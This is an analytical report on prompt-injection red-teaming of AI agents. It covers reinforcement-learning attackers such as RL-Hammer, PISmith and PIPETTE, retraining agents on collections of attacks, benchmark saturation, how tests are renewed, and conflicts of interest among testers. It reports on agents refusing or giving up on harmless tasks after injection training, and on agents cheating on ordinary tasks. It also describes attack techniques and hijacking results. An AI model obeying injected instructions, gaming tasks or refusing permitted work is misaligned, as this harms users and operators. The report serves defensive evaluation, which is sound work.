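The 0.05% measures resistance to the attacker that helped train the model, and other attackers have succeeded much more often. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about a fifth of the time in two tests described earlier, Gray Swan's benchmark with 15 tries and Trajectory Labs' test without permission checks. If each try had an independent 0.05% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed less than 1% of the time. Those two tests used indirect injections, so the gap does not measure overfitting directly, but it is what one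 would expect if resistance to GPT-Red carried over only partly to other attackers.

The threat model also limits what agents can learn from the training. GPT-Red changes a single tool result or a small set of files, so its attacks do not cover a campaign that plants text in several places. OpenAI says that the training did not harm ordinary capabilities and that the company designed tasks to check for needless refusals.

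### Two collections of attacks compared

Like GPT-Red, the attackers RL-Hammer and PISmith are trained by reinforcement learning. This is difficult against a robust model because almost every attempt fails. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, address this by training RL-Hammer on an easy target and a hard one at the same time. Techniques it learns on the easy target sometimes work on the hard one. RL-Hammer reached a 98% success rate against GPT-4o on InjecAgent, where the original attacks never worked.

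*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) instead gives rare successes extra weight and encourages varied wording while most attempts are failing. Across 13 tests of a model trained to resist injections, its success rate on a single try, the usual measure, was 87%, against 48% for RL-Hammer.

In *PIPETTE* (November 2026), He, Wang and colleagues asked whether retraining an agent on a stronger attacker's attacks also repairs it better. They ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282, although it made twice as many attempts.

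He and colleagues then retrained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo. They used three attack methods that were absent from both copies' training: a stored set of attacks and two adaptive searches with about 250 attempts per task. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection did worse. The most successful of the three methods hijacked it in 19 of the 40 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 (27.5%) for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

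The experiment also included a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a second training method, in which the model imitates its own behaviour from runs without an attack. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack method hijacked in each case. The last column covers attacks by He and colleagues' own attacker, part of a system called PIPETTE.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
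|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker repair in three of the four cases, but two of those differences are only one or two tasks. They are also almost no evidence about the effect of collection size, because the two attackers found nearly the same number of attacks on Llama (1,783 and 1,671). The argument therefore depends mostly on the gap between 19 and 11. If the two copies were equally robust and the results on different tasks were independent, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

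With no attack present, the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks completed fewer of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks than the copy trained on PISmith's (53 versus 59). An agent that fails at more ordinary tasks may also fail at more of the attacker's, so part of the apparent advantage of RL-Hammer's collection may come from lost ability.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, sums up the result as "The bigger pile lost", but also warns that the test was small and the tasks were hard. He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them when Qwen3-4B was unprotected. The evidence is enough to reject the assumption that more successful attacks always make a better repair, but it does not show that a larger collection of attacks does harm. PIPETTE's collection was the largest of the three and gave the best repair in every row.

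### Many wordings of a few techniques

He et al. explain this by saying that PISmith kept finding the same few techniques. The attacker gets the same reward for its thousandth success with one technique as for its first success with another. Once it learns, for example, that agents can be misled into thinking the user's task is already finished, training pushes it to repeat that claim across tasks. Likewise, a developer who trained a model on the 63 nearly identical attacks from the Injection Arena would mostly be teaching it about one weakness.

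According to Yin and colleagues, the narrowing begins when nearly all attempts fail. Training reinforces the few that happened to work, so later attempts come to resemble them, and the attacker stops exploring before it finds anything better. PISmith's reward for varied wording delays the narrowing, but the reward shrinks once attacks start to succeed.

Rewarding an attacker for variety is difficult because a program has to measure how much the attacks differ. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained an attacker to produce attacks unlike its past attempts. Wen and colleagues later tried four measures of diversity with RL-Hammer. The diversity scores rose, but often because the attacker had changed capital letters or put irrelevant text in front of the same attack. Damianakis and Psounis note that most earlier injection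 attackers aimed for success and efficiency and did not explicitly aim for diversity.

He and colleagues measured techniques instead of wording by having a language model describe how each successful attack worked, then reducing the descriptions to 32 basic techniques. A second model rated, from 0 to 1, how well the techniques in a collection explained a set of attacks from other sources. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2. PISmith's score stopped rising after the first 50 of 250 training steps, while PIPETTE's attacker eventually reached about 0.6.

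These scores fit the explanation but do not prove it. Nobody has checked the rating model against human judgement, and He and colleagues do not claim that narrow coverage is the only cause. Both older attackers levelled off early, which may explain why neither repair was thorough, but not why PISmith's was worse. A more direct test would be to train copies of one model on equal-sized samples from each collection, then vary the number of techniques while keeping the number of attacks fixed.

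### PIPETTE's own repair

PIPETTE's attacker earns an additional reward for each attack, equal to

success × (1 − coverage),

where success is 1 or 0, and coverage is the score for how well the techniques already found explain the new attack. A reworded version of an old attack earns almost nothing extra, and neither does an original attack that fails. The system rebuilds its list of techniques every 25 steps, so a new technique soon stops counting as new.

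The second half of PIPETTE retrains the agent. It teaches the model to check, before each action, whether the latest material contains instructions and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. It also scores every word fragment the model writes, using

log [P(fragment | told to ignore the injection) / P(fragment | told to follow it)].

The model itself computes the two probabilities, once with each instruction added to its prompt. A positive score means that a fragment fits the user's task better than the attacker's. The model therefore gets feedback on where a run went wrong, which a single score for the whole run would not provide.

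Stored attacks almost never worked on the retrained agents. On AgentDojo, they succeeded in less than 0.5% of cases on average against both small models. The two adaptive searches succeeded more often on the 40 hard tasks. The table gives the success rate of the more effective search and, in the last two columns, the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack.

| Model | Attack success before PIPETTE | After PIPETTE | Tasks done before | After |
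|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 2.5% | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% | 50.5% | 49.5% |

The number of completed tasks differed by one out of 97 for each model. Qwen3-4B, which He and colleagues left out of this comparison, went from 60 tasks to 63, also well within chance. The repair therefore seems to have reduced ordinary usefulness very little.

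The 10% figure is less certain. It comes from four tasks out of 40, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 24% on similar tasks. The attacking model also had only four billion parameters, and its prompts contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. Given the results of Kurakin and colleagues, a more capable attacking model would probably exceed 10%.

PIPETTE also goes through the repair cycle only once. Its attacker trains only against the original model, so the training data cannot cover any weakness that the repair creates. He and colleagues leave further rounds to future work and suspect that a new attacker might succeed too rarely against the repaired model to learn anything.

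### Held-out tests for narrow repairs

A developer can find out what retraining has taught a model by testing the model on material left out of training. The faults this reveals depend on which material was left out.

| What the model may have learned | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The wording of particular attacks | The same techniques in new words |
| A few techniques | Techniques left out of training |
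| Signs of attack in certain tools | Known techniques in tools left out of training |
| The habits of one automated attacker | A different attacker working on the repaired model |
| To stop when something looks suspicious | Attacked tasks, scored on whether the user's task gets done |
| To ignore all instructions in documents | Harmless documents whose instructions the user wants followed |
| To do less in general | Ordinary tasks with no attack |

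Few repairs are put through all of these checks. Google DeepMind tested on tools and conversations it had kept out of training, but used the same kinds of attacker in both. Shi and colleagues accept that protection against unknown attacks is "unquantifiable". The study by He and colleagues used different attackers and user tasks in testing than in training. However, its training tasks came from a benchmark that extends AgentDojo, so the two benchmarks share tools for email, calendars, banking and files, and some of the attackers' goals are similar.

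### Repairs that stop agents from working

An agent that meets an injection must ignore it and still use the material around it, whereas a chatbot facing a jailbreak attempt only has to refuse. The recruiter's agent, for example, still has to score the CV that contains the hidden line. Standard training can teach the agent to give up instead. If the reward is 1 when the agent finishes the user's task without obeying the attacker, and 0 otherwise, then quitting and being hijacked both get 0, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes.

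In an experiment by He and colleagues, imitation training made agents harder to hijack than reinforcement learning did, but it also reduced task completion more. Llama 3.1 8B completed 39 of 97 ordinary tasks before training and only 15 or 16 after imitation training on the two older collections. Filters can also reduce task completion, because some discard entire suspicious documents. Under one stored attack, PromptGuard held the hijacking rate on Qwen3-4B to 0.2%, but the agent finished the user's task only 16% of the time. With PIPETTE, the agent was hijacked 1.4% of the time and finished the task 58% of the time.

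*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found a more extreme failure in models trained to resist injections. They failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, before reading any outside material, compared with 3% for the baseline without that training. They also refused many harmless requests, yet 73% to 86% of attacks still succeeded. The paper attributes this to the models learning surface features of attacks without understanding them. Retraining could therefore leave some operators with agents that complete less work and are little more secure.

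Reporting hijackings and completed tasks separately can still mislead, because an agent may finish both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. He and colleagues compared PIPETTE with SecOPD, another training method, on Qwen3.6-27B. Under the stronger search, the SecOPD agent completed 92.5% of the users' tasks and the PIPETTE agent 90%, but the SecOPD agent also carried out the attacker's task in 30% of cases, against 5% for the PIPETTE agent. The share of runs in which the agent completed only the user's task must therefore be between 62.5% and 70% for SecOPD and between 85% and 90% for PIPETTE.

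## Renewing the tests and comparing results over time

When developers train their agents on the attacks from one campaign, those attacks become less useful for testing the next agent, so organisers have to renew their tests. But each renewal changes what the success rate measures. Anyone tracking whether agents are getting safer therefore needs a way to connect the new results with the old ones.

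### Why attack tests age

The ART benchmark, which stores attacks from the 2025 Challenge, was informative for about a year. In early 2025, ten of its attacks were enough to break most models in nearly every scenario. By spring 2026, a single attack succeeded 0.1% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for that model. Even with 100 attacks per scenario, the rate stayed close to zero. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, had single-attack rates of roughly 18% and 14%, so the benchmark became saturated within about one generation of Anthropic's models.

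Part of this ageing is intentional. After the Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on downloadable ones, so that the company could work on the weaknesses. A lower score on those attacks afterwards is a real improvement, but it may not extend to other attacks. Attacks can also end up in training data by accident, because developers collect text from the public web, where somebody may have posted them.

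Products also change. When companies withdraw old models, a test is left with attacks on agents that nobody can use any more. The remaining agents gain new tools. Kahn reports that most AI applications were chatbots when Gray Swan opened its Arena, the website that hosts its competitions, in September 2024. An agent can now come across hidden text on a scam website or an image an attacker posted to a forum. A test designed around emails and chats can't include such attacks, so its score can stay the same while the real risk grows.

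Saturation also makes the remaining differences between models unreliable. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in five of 7,124 runs on a newer injection benchmark from Gray Swan. A later model with two successful attacks would look 60% safer, but if the true rate had not changed, chance would produce two or fewer about one time in eight. The benchmark still separated other companies' models, most of which had a 24% to 53% chance of failing within 15 attempts. OpenAI had run into saturation by July, when Wallace and colleagues gave it as a reason for building GPT-Red.

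### Ways to renew a test

Language researchers tried renewing their tests repeatedly before commercial agents existed. Dynabench, a platform that Facebook's AI researchers opened in 2020, asked people to write examples that a current model would get wrong but another person would get right. Researchers could then train a new model on the successful examples and invite people to fool that one. The test became harder as the models improved. But each round's examples targeted a different model, so scores from different rounds were not directly comparable.

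Organisers of attack campaigns face the same trade-off, and each way of renewing a test handles it differently.

| Way to renew the test | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| New competition on the old scenarios | Human invention and a comparable task | Surprise, since attackers and developers know the scenarios |
| New scenarios | Relevance to current tools and products | Direct comparison with earlier rounds |
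| Automated generation | Low cost and fresh attacks for every model | Variety, and comparability if the attacking model changes |
| Attacks from real incidents | Evidence that the attack worked outside a laboratory | Attacks that nobody noticed or reported |
| Private items | The same questions for many models over several years | Outsiders' ability to check the questions |

New scenarios do not guarantee new attacks. In *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, the cloud computing company Lambda describes a contest it ran with the University of California, Berkeley. Attacking agents competed against defending agents in 21 scenarios that the organisers had held back. Lambda grouped the 1,433 winning attacks and found that a substantial share used the same persuasive moves in different settings. For example, the trick that got a false approval past an expenses agent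 also made a supply agent order 50 times too much stock.

An organiser who replaces every scenario may therefore still collect last year's attacks, only reworded. Automated generation can have the same problem on a larger scale, since Zorz warns that thousands of successful attacks may be one attack repeated. Counting techniques not recorded in earlier rounds would be a better way to check whether a renewal had worked than counting scenarios or attacks.

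Real incidents such as EchoLeak reveal techniques that a test's designers might never have thought of. But the developer has usually fixed the specific flaw by the time an incident becomes public, so the test writer has to generalise from the incident, and the generalised version may not resemble what a criminal would try next.

### What followed the promise of quarterly updates

When Dziemian and colleagues published the Injection Arena results in March 2026, they wrote that they would "endeavor to deliver quarterly updates" through further competitions, each with new scenarios and the latest models. They gave saturation as a reason, noting that the best models had passed 90% on several well-known capability tests within a year of those tests' release.

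Gray Swan had updated the benchmark by September. The version in Anthropic's system card, labeled "Q1+Q2 2026," contains 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Anthropic reports that nine of the scenarios and 670 of the attacks were not in its earlier results. If Gray Swan removed nothing, the version Anthropic used in July had 28 scenarios and 1,134 attacks.

On 20 October, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. According to Kahn, it offered $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the Injection Arena's $40,000, and added scenarios every week until 2 November. Another contest, Hazard Hunt, ran from 16 to 27 November. By 2 December, Gray Swan was publishing results from Indirect Prompt Injection Benchmark 2.0.

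Gray Swan counts 19 competitions since September 2024, or about one every six weeks, so it has kept up the promised pace. But the results do not form a single quarterly series, because the contests have different names, rules and prizes, and the benchmark's contents have changed at least once.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* collects many of the results. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data, and promises to publish every result. The site also has an independence policy, a way to report errors and a changelog. When a score has changed, readers can check the changelog to see whether Gray Swan changed the data or the chart.

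Some percentages on the tracker measure things other than resistance to attack. In the report on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the 5.7% for chemical misuse is the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets past the model's safeguards. The 8.0% for reward hacking is the share of ordinary tasks on which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, with no attacker present. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That may be true, but a low cheating rate doesn't show that a model resists attacks, because a model that never cheats could still obey an instruction hidden in an email.

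### Why two rounds cannot be compared directly

The Injection Arena and Hazard Hunt both produced break rates per attempt, and a reader might well put them side by side.

| | Injection Arena | Hazard Hunt, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest rate | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.3% (GPT-6.1 Terra) |
| Highest rate | 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 11.4% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |
| Models ranked | 13 | 24 |
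| Participants | 464 | 4,508 |
| What counts as an attempt | One chat | One message from the user |
| Companies' filters | Off | On |

The best result improved from 0.5% to 0.3%, while the worst worsened from 8.5% to 11.4%. Neither change shows whether agents became safer, because the best and worst models are different ones this time. The ranking also includes nearly twice as many models, which would tend to widen the spread even if the typical model had stayed the same.

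Counting messages instead of chats can by itself lower the break rate. If a participant needs five messages to break an agent in one conversation, the organiser records one break in one attempt when counting chats, but one in five when counting messages. Active filters also tend to lower the rate. Dziemian and colleagues had asked companies to turn their filters off, whereas Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that every model on the public Arena now has its guardrails on.

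The participants also changed. Hazard Hunt attracted about ten times as many people, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 broke anything. A large group of beginners lowers the average success rate by adding failed attempts, without making any agent harder for an expert to break.

These effects are hard to separate in Terra's case. In the July figures that Schneier quotes, attackers had a 30.4% chance of breaking an earlier version, GPT-5.6 Terra, within 15 attempts, compared with 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. Four months later, GPT-6.1 Terra had the lowest break rate of 24 models. OpenAI may have greatly improved the model, or Hazard Hunt may have tested something Terra was already good at. Including GPT-5.6 Terra in the November contest would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

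### Keeping some models and scenarios the same

An organiser can make rounds comparable by including some old models and old scenarios in each new round. In September, Anthropic reported scores for older models on the enlarged injection benchmark. Opus 5 failed within 15 attempts 4.8% of the time, up from 2.0% in July. Fable 5 failed 6.5% of the time, while Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, had failed 2.6% of the time in July. The new rates were about 2.4 and 2.5 times the July rates, which suggests that the new benchmark was harder.

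On the September benchmark, Fable 5.1 failed 1.0% of the time and Opus 5 failed 4.8% of the time, so Fable 5.1 failed about a fifth as often. If that benchmark had not included older models, a reader would have compared Fable 5.1's 1.0% with Opus 5's 2.0% from July and concluded that the failure rate had halved.

But the setup had also changed. In September, Anthropic's safety classifiers passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had a failure rate of 5.5% in July. This may have raised the rate for Opus 5. Anthropic argues that the switch does not reduce robustness, because Fable 5's failure rate was 1.13% in runs that went to the older model and 1.43% in the rest. But most of the switched runs were coding tasks, where attacks seldom succeed with either model, so the two rates do not show whether switching reduces robustness. Comparing only coding tasks would be more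 informative.

An invented example shows what organisers can learn by keeping old scenarios as well. Suppose agent A has an attack success rate of 4.0% in spring. In autumn, the organisers keep half of the spring scenarios, replace the other half, and test both agent A and its successor, agent B. They announce a rate of 2.0% for agent B. Each agent receives as many attempts on the kept scenarios as on the new ones, and agent A's average rate on the kept scenarios was also 4.0% in spring.

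| | Spring | Autumn, kept scenarios | Autumn, new scenarios | Autumn, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Agent B | not tested | 2.4% | 1.6% | 2.0% |

Agent B did slightly worse than agent A under the same conditions, although the announcement suggests that the failure rate halved. Agent A's rate on the kept scenarios fell from 4.0% to 2.0% even though neither the agent nor the scenarios had changed, so this drop must be due to changes in the attackers, the rules or the judge, or to chance. The new scenarios were also easier, which brought agent A's overall rate down further, to 1.6%.

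The gap between the two agents in autumn may itself be due to chance. With 20,000 attempts on each agent, a gap of 0.4 percentage points would be about three standard errors if all attempts were independent. If a few busy participants made most of the attempts, the real standard error could easily be three times as large, and the organisers could not say which agent was safer.

Keeping old scenarios can also reveal a fix that works only on those scenarios. Agent B would still have an overall rate of 2.0% if it failed 0.2% of the time on the kept scenarios and 3.8% on the new ones. That pattern would suggest that its developer had trained it on the old scenarios. Organisers should therefore publish the two rates separately.

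A suitable old model can be hard to find because companies withdraw their models or change them without renaming them. Downloadable models are more dependable references because anyone can keep a copy, but most are much easier to break. A reference model that fails half the time can show that a test has become harder in general, but it is a poor guide to the rare attacks that still work on the strongest agents.

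Anthropic now excludes models that took part in the competitions from its results, because the benchmark contains attacks tailored to them. This makes the comparison between current models fairer, but it removes some of the models most useful for comparing results with earlier rounds. Organisers could avoid this trade-off by keeping a few reference models out of every competition and running each version of the benchmark on them.

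### The shrinking pool of capable attackers

Even with the same models and scenarios, a round's results depend on who takes part. Fredrikson told Kahn that the number of people able and willing to attack the strongest models has fallen. In 2024, the Arena's best participant was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at persuading models to break their rules. Attackers could break some downloadable models within minutes, and usually needed no more than about a day for the best-defended ones. Setting up an attack on an agent now takes much more technical knowledge.

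The Arena's overall community has not shrunk. Kahn puts it at about 15,000 people, based on its chat server, and Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises more than 23,000. Neither number measures how many of them can break a current agent. The 1,179 people who broke something in Hazard Hunt are a better indication, though that count includes people who broke only the weakest models.

When skilled attackers leave, agents can appear to have become safer. Suppose 100 experts succeed in 5% of their attempts and 900 beginners in 0.5% of theirs, and everyone makes the same number of attempts. The overall success rate is 0.95%. If half the experts leave, the rate falls to 0.74%, although every agent is as easy to break as before. Conversely, if the technical difficulty drives away beginners first, the overall rate rises.

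Gray Swan is trying to train more attackers. The new Arena has beginners' challenges that stay open between contests, certificates, and a route into paid testing work for the best participants. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. Training may keep the contests supplied with attackers, but it makes the average participant differ even more from one round to the next.

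Organisers could partly correct for changes in who takes part by reporting separate success rates for people who attacked in both rounds. The comparison would be imperfect because these people will have gained experience, but their results against unchanged reference models would show roughly how much they had improved. A fixed automated attacker would provide a steadier standard. It would become less useful as agents learned to resist it, but a fall in its success rate could not come from a change in participants.

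### Private items and outside checking

Private test items go out of date more slowly, so testers can use the same ones on models released years apart. Keeping them private also protects users, since a published collection of working attacks would help criminals. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the items for mistakes, as other researchers did with τ-bench, whose tasks they could read. They found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks.

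Developers can also obtain private items during testing. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the attack there. After that, only a contract or its own rules would stop the developer from keeping the text for training. Keeping items private therefore protects well against accidental leaks through the public web, but less well against use by developers, who have the greatest interest in a good score.

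Dziemian and colleagues published the software for running the scenarios but not the attack texts, and offered to run the full benchmark for others on request. They did release 95 attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen model but no closed model. These attacks fail against the strongest agents, which makes them fairly safe to release but of little help in checking those agents' scores.

The full data went to the UK and US government institutes, which is a substantial safeguard because they have the expertise to check it and do not sell models. But NIST, CAISI's parent agency, describes CAISI as a partner in the research, and people from both institutes co-authored it. A reviewer who had no part in the design might see problems that the partners no longer notice.

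Publishing the test items after a delay would let more people check them. An organiser could publish a digital fingerprint of the test when it begins, then release the items once a new version has replaced them. The fingerprint would let anyone confirm that the items had not been altered in the meantime. Outsiders would find mistakes too late to correct the first news reports, but their findings would still help people judge whether to trust the next version. The most dangerous attacks might have to stay private for longer, especially if they still worked on current products.

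### Testing companies that pay the tester

Four model developers, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, sponsored the $300,000 contest. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, with vetted participants who sign confidentiality agreements. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers these companies independent testing and "findings rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Gray Swan therefore depends on the goodwill of companies whose models it publicly ranks.

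Some evidence suggests that sponsorship does not lead to better scores. Google DeepMind helped fund the 2025 Challenge, and its Gemini 2.5 Pro came last in the Injection Arena. The tracker now shows Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheating in 18.6% of runs, only weeks after Google DeepMind sponsored a contest. A tester trying to flatter its sponsors would probably not have published these results.

A sponsor can train its next models on the attacks it receives, which can give it an advantage over companies that don't participate, even if no one acts dishonestly. Later rankings may therefore partly reflect which companies participated.

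Gray Swan's own products create a further conflict of interest. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break in November. The tracker's December changelog mentions a result for it on the new injection benchmark, with the added label "Gray Swan Cygnet". The label suggests that Gray Swan modified or protected this version. If so, Gray Swan had a commercial interest in the score on a test it wrote and ran. An outside organisation should repeat the measurement before anyone uses it to choose a product.

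An independence policy is most useful if it states in advance whether sponsors can see scenarios before the contest, whether they can delay or block a result, and how much of the tester's income comes from each sponsor. Even under a strict policy, the tester still depends on its sponsors for income, just as an auditing firm depends on the companies that pay it to audit their accounts. A second tester with different customers provides a partial check.

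### FrontierBreach as a commercial alternative

One such tester is PromptArmor, which sells security services to businesses that use AI products. Its *FrontierBreach* ranks 22 models on office work such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor generalised attacks that its researchers had found in real products, then used software to insert them into GDPval, an existing collection of professional tasks. The attacker's goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. PromptArmor can renew the test by running newly discovered attacks through the same process or by inserting the old ones into a different collection of tasks.

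The attack success rates range from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5. GPT-6 Astra has a rate of 7.6%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5 both have 10.0%. PromptArmor publishes a margin of error for each rate, which many company reports leave out. The margins for GPT-6 Astra (3.8 points) and Fable 5.2 (4.2 points) are too wide to tell which is safer.

The true margins of error may be even wider. Every published rate corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 210, and PromptArmor labels the results "k=5", which may mean five runs of each of 42 cases. In that case the runs are not independent, but the published margins are about what 200 independent tests would give. If the correlation between runs of the same case is 0.5, the margin for Fable 5.2 should be about 7 points. Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% would be five successes, possibly all from a single case.

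PromptArmor advertises high attack success rates as a strength of its test, and says that FrontierBreach is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. It also argues that existing benchmarks use outdated attacks that fail on the strongest models. That argument is too broad, although ART's rapid saturation gives it some support. On Gray Swan's September benchmark, attackers still had at least a 9.2% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against every non-Anthropic model. PromptArmor also has an obvious interest in the claim, because businesses that believe their agents are vulnerable are more likely to buy protection.

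Model developers pay for much of Gray Swan's work and would rather see low failure rates, so it helps that the two testers agree on some large differences. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark in July (20.0% against 2.0%), and more than three times as often on FrontierBreach (33.3% against 10.0%). The attacks, tasks and number of tries differed between the tests, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but which model did better probably does not depend on who ran the test.
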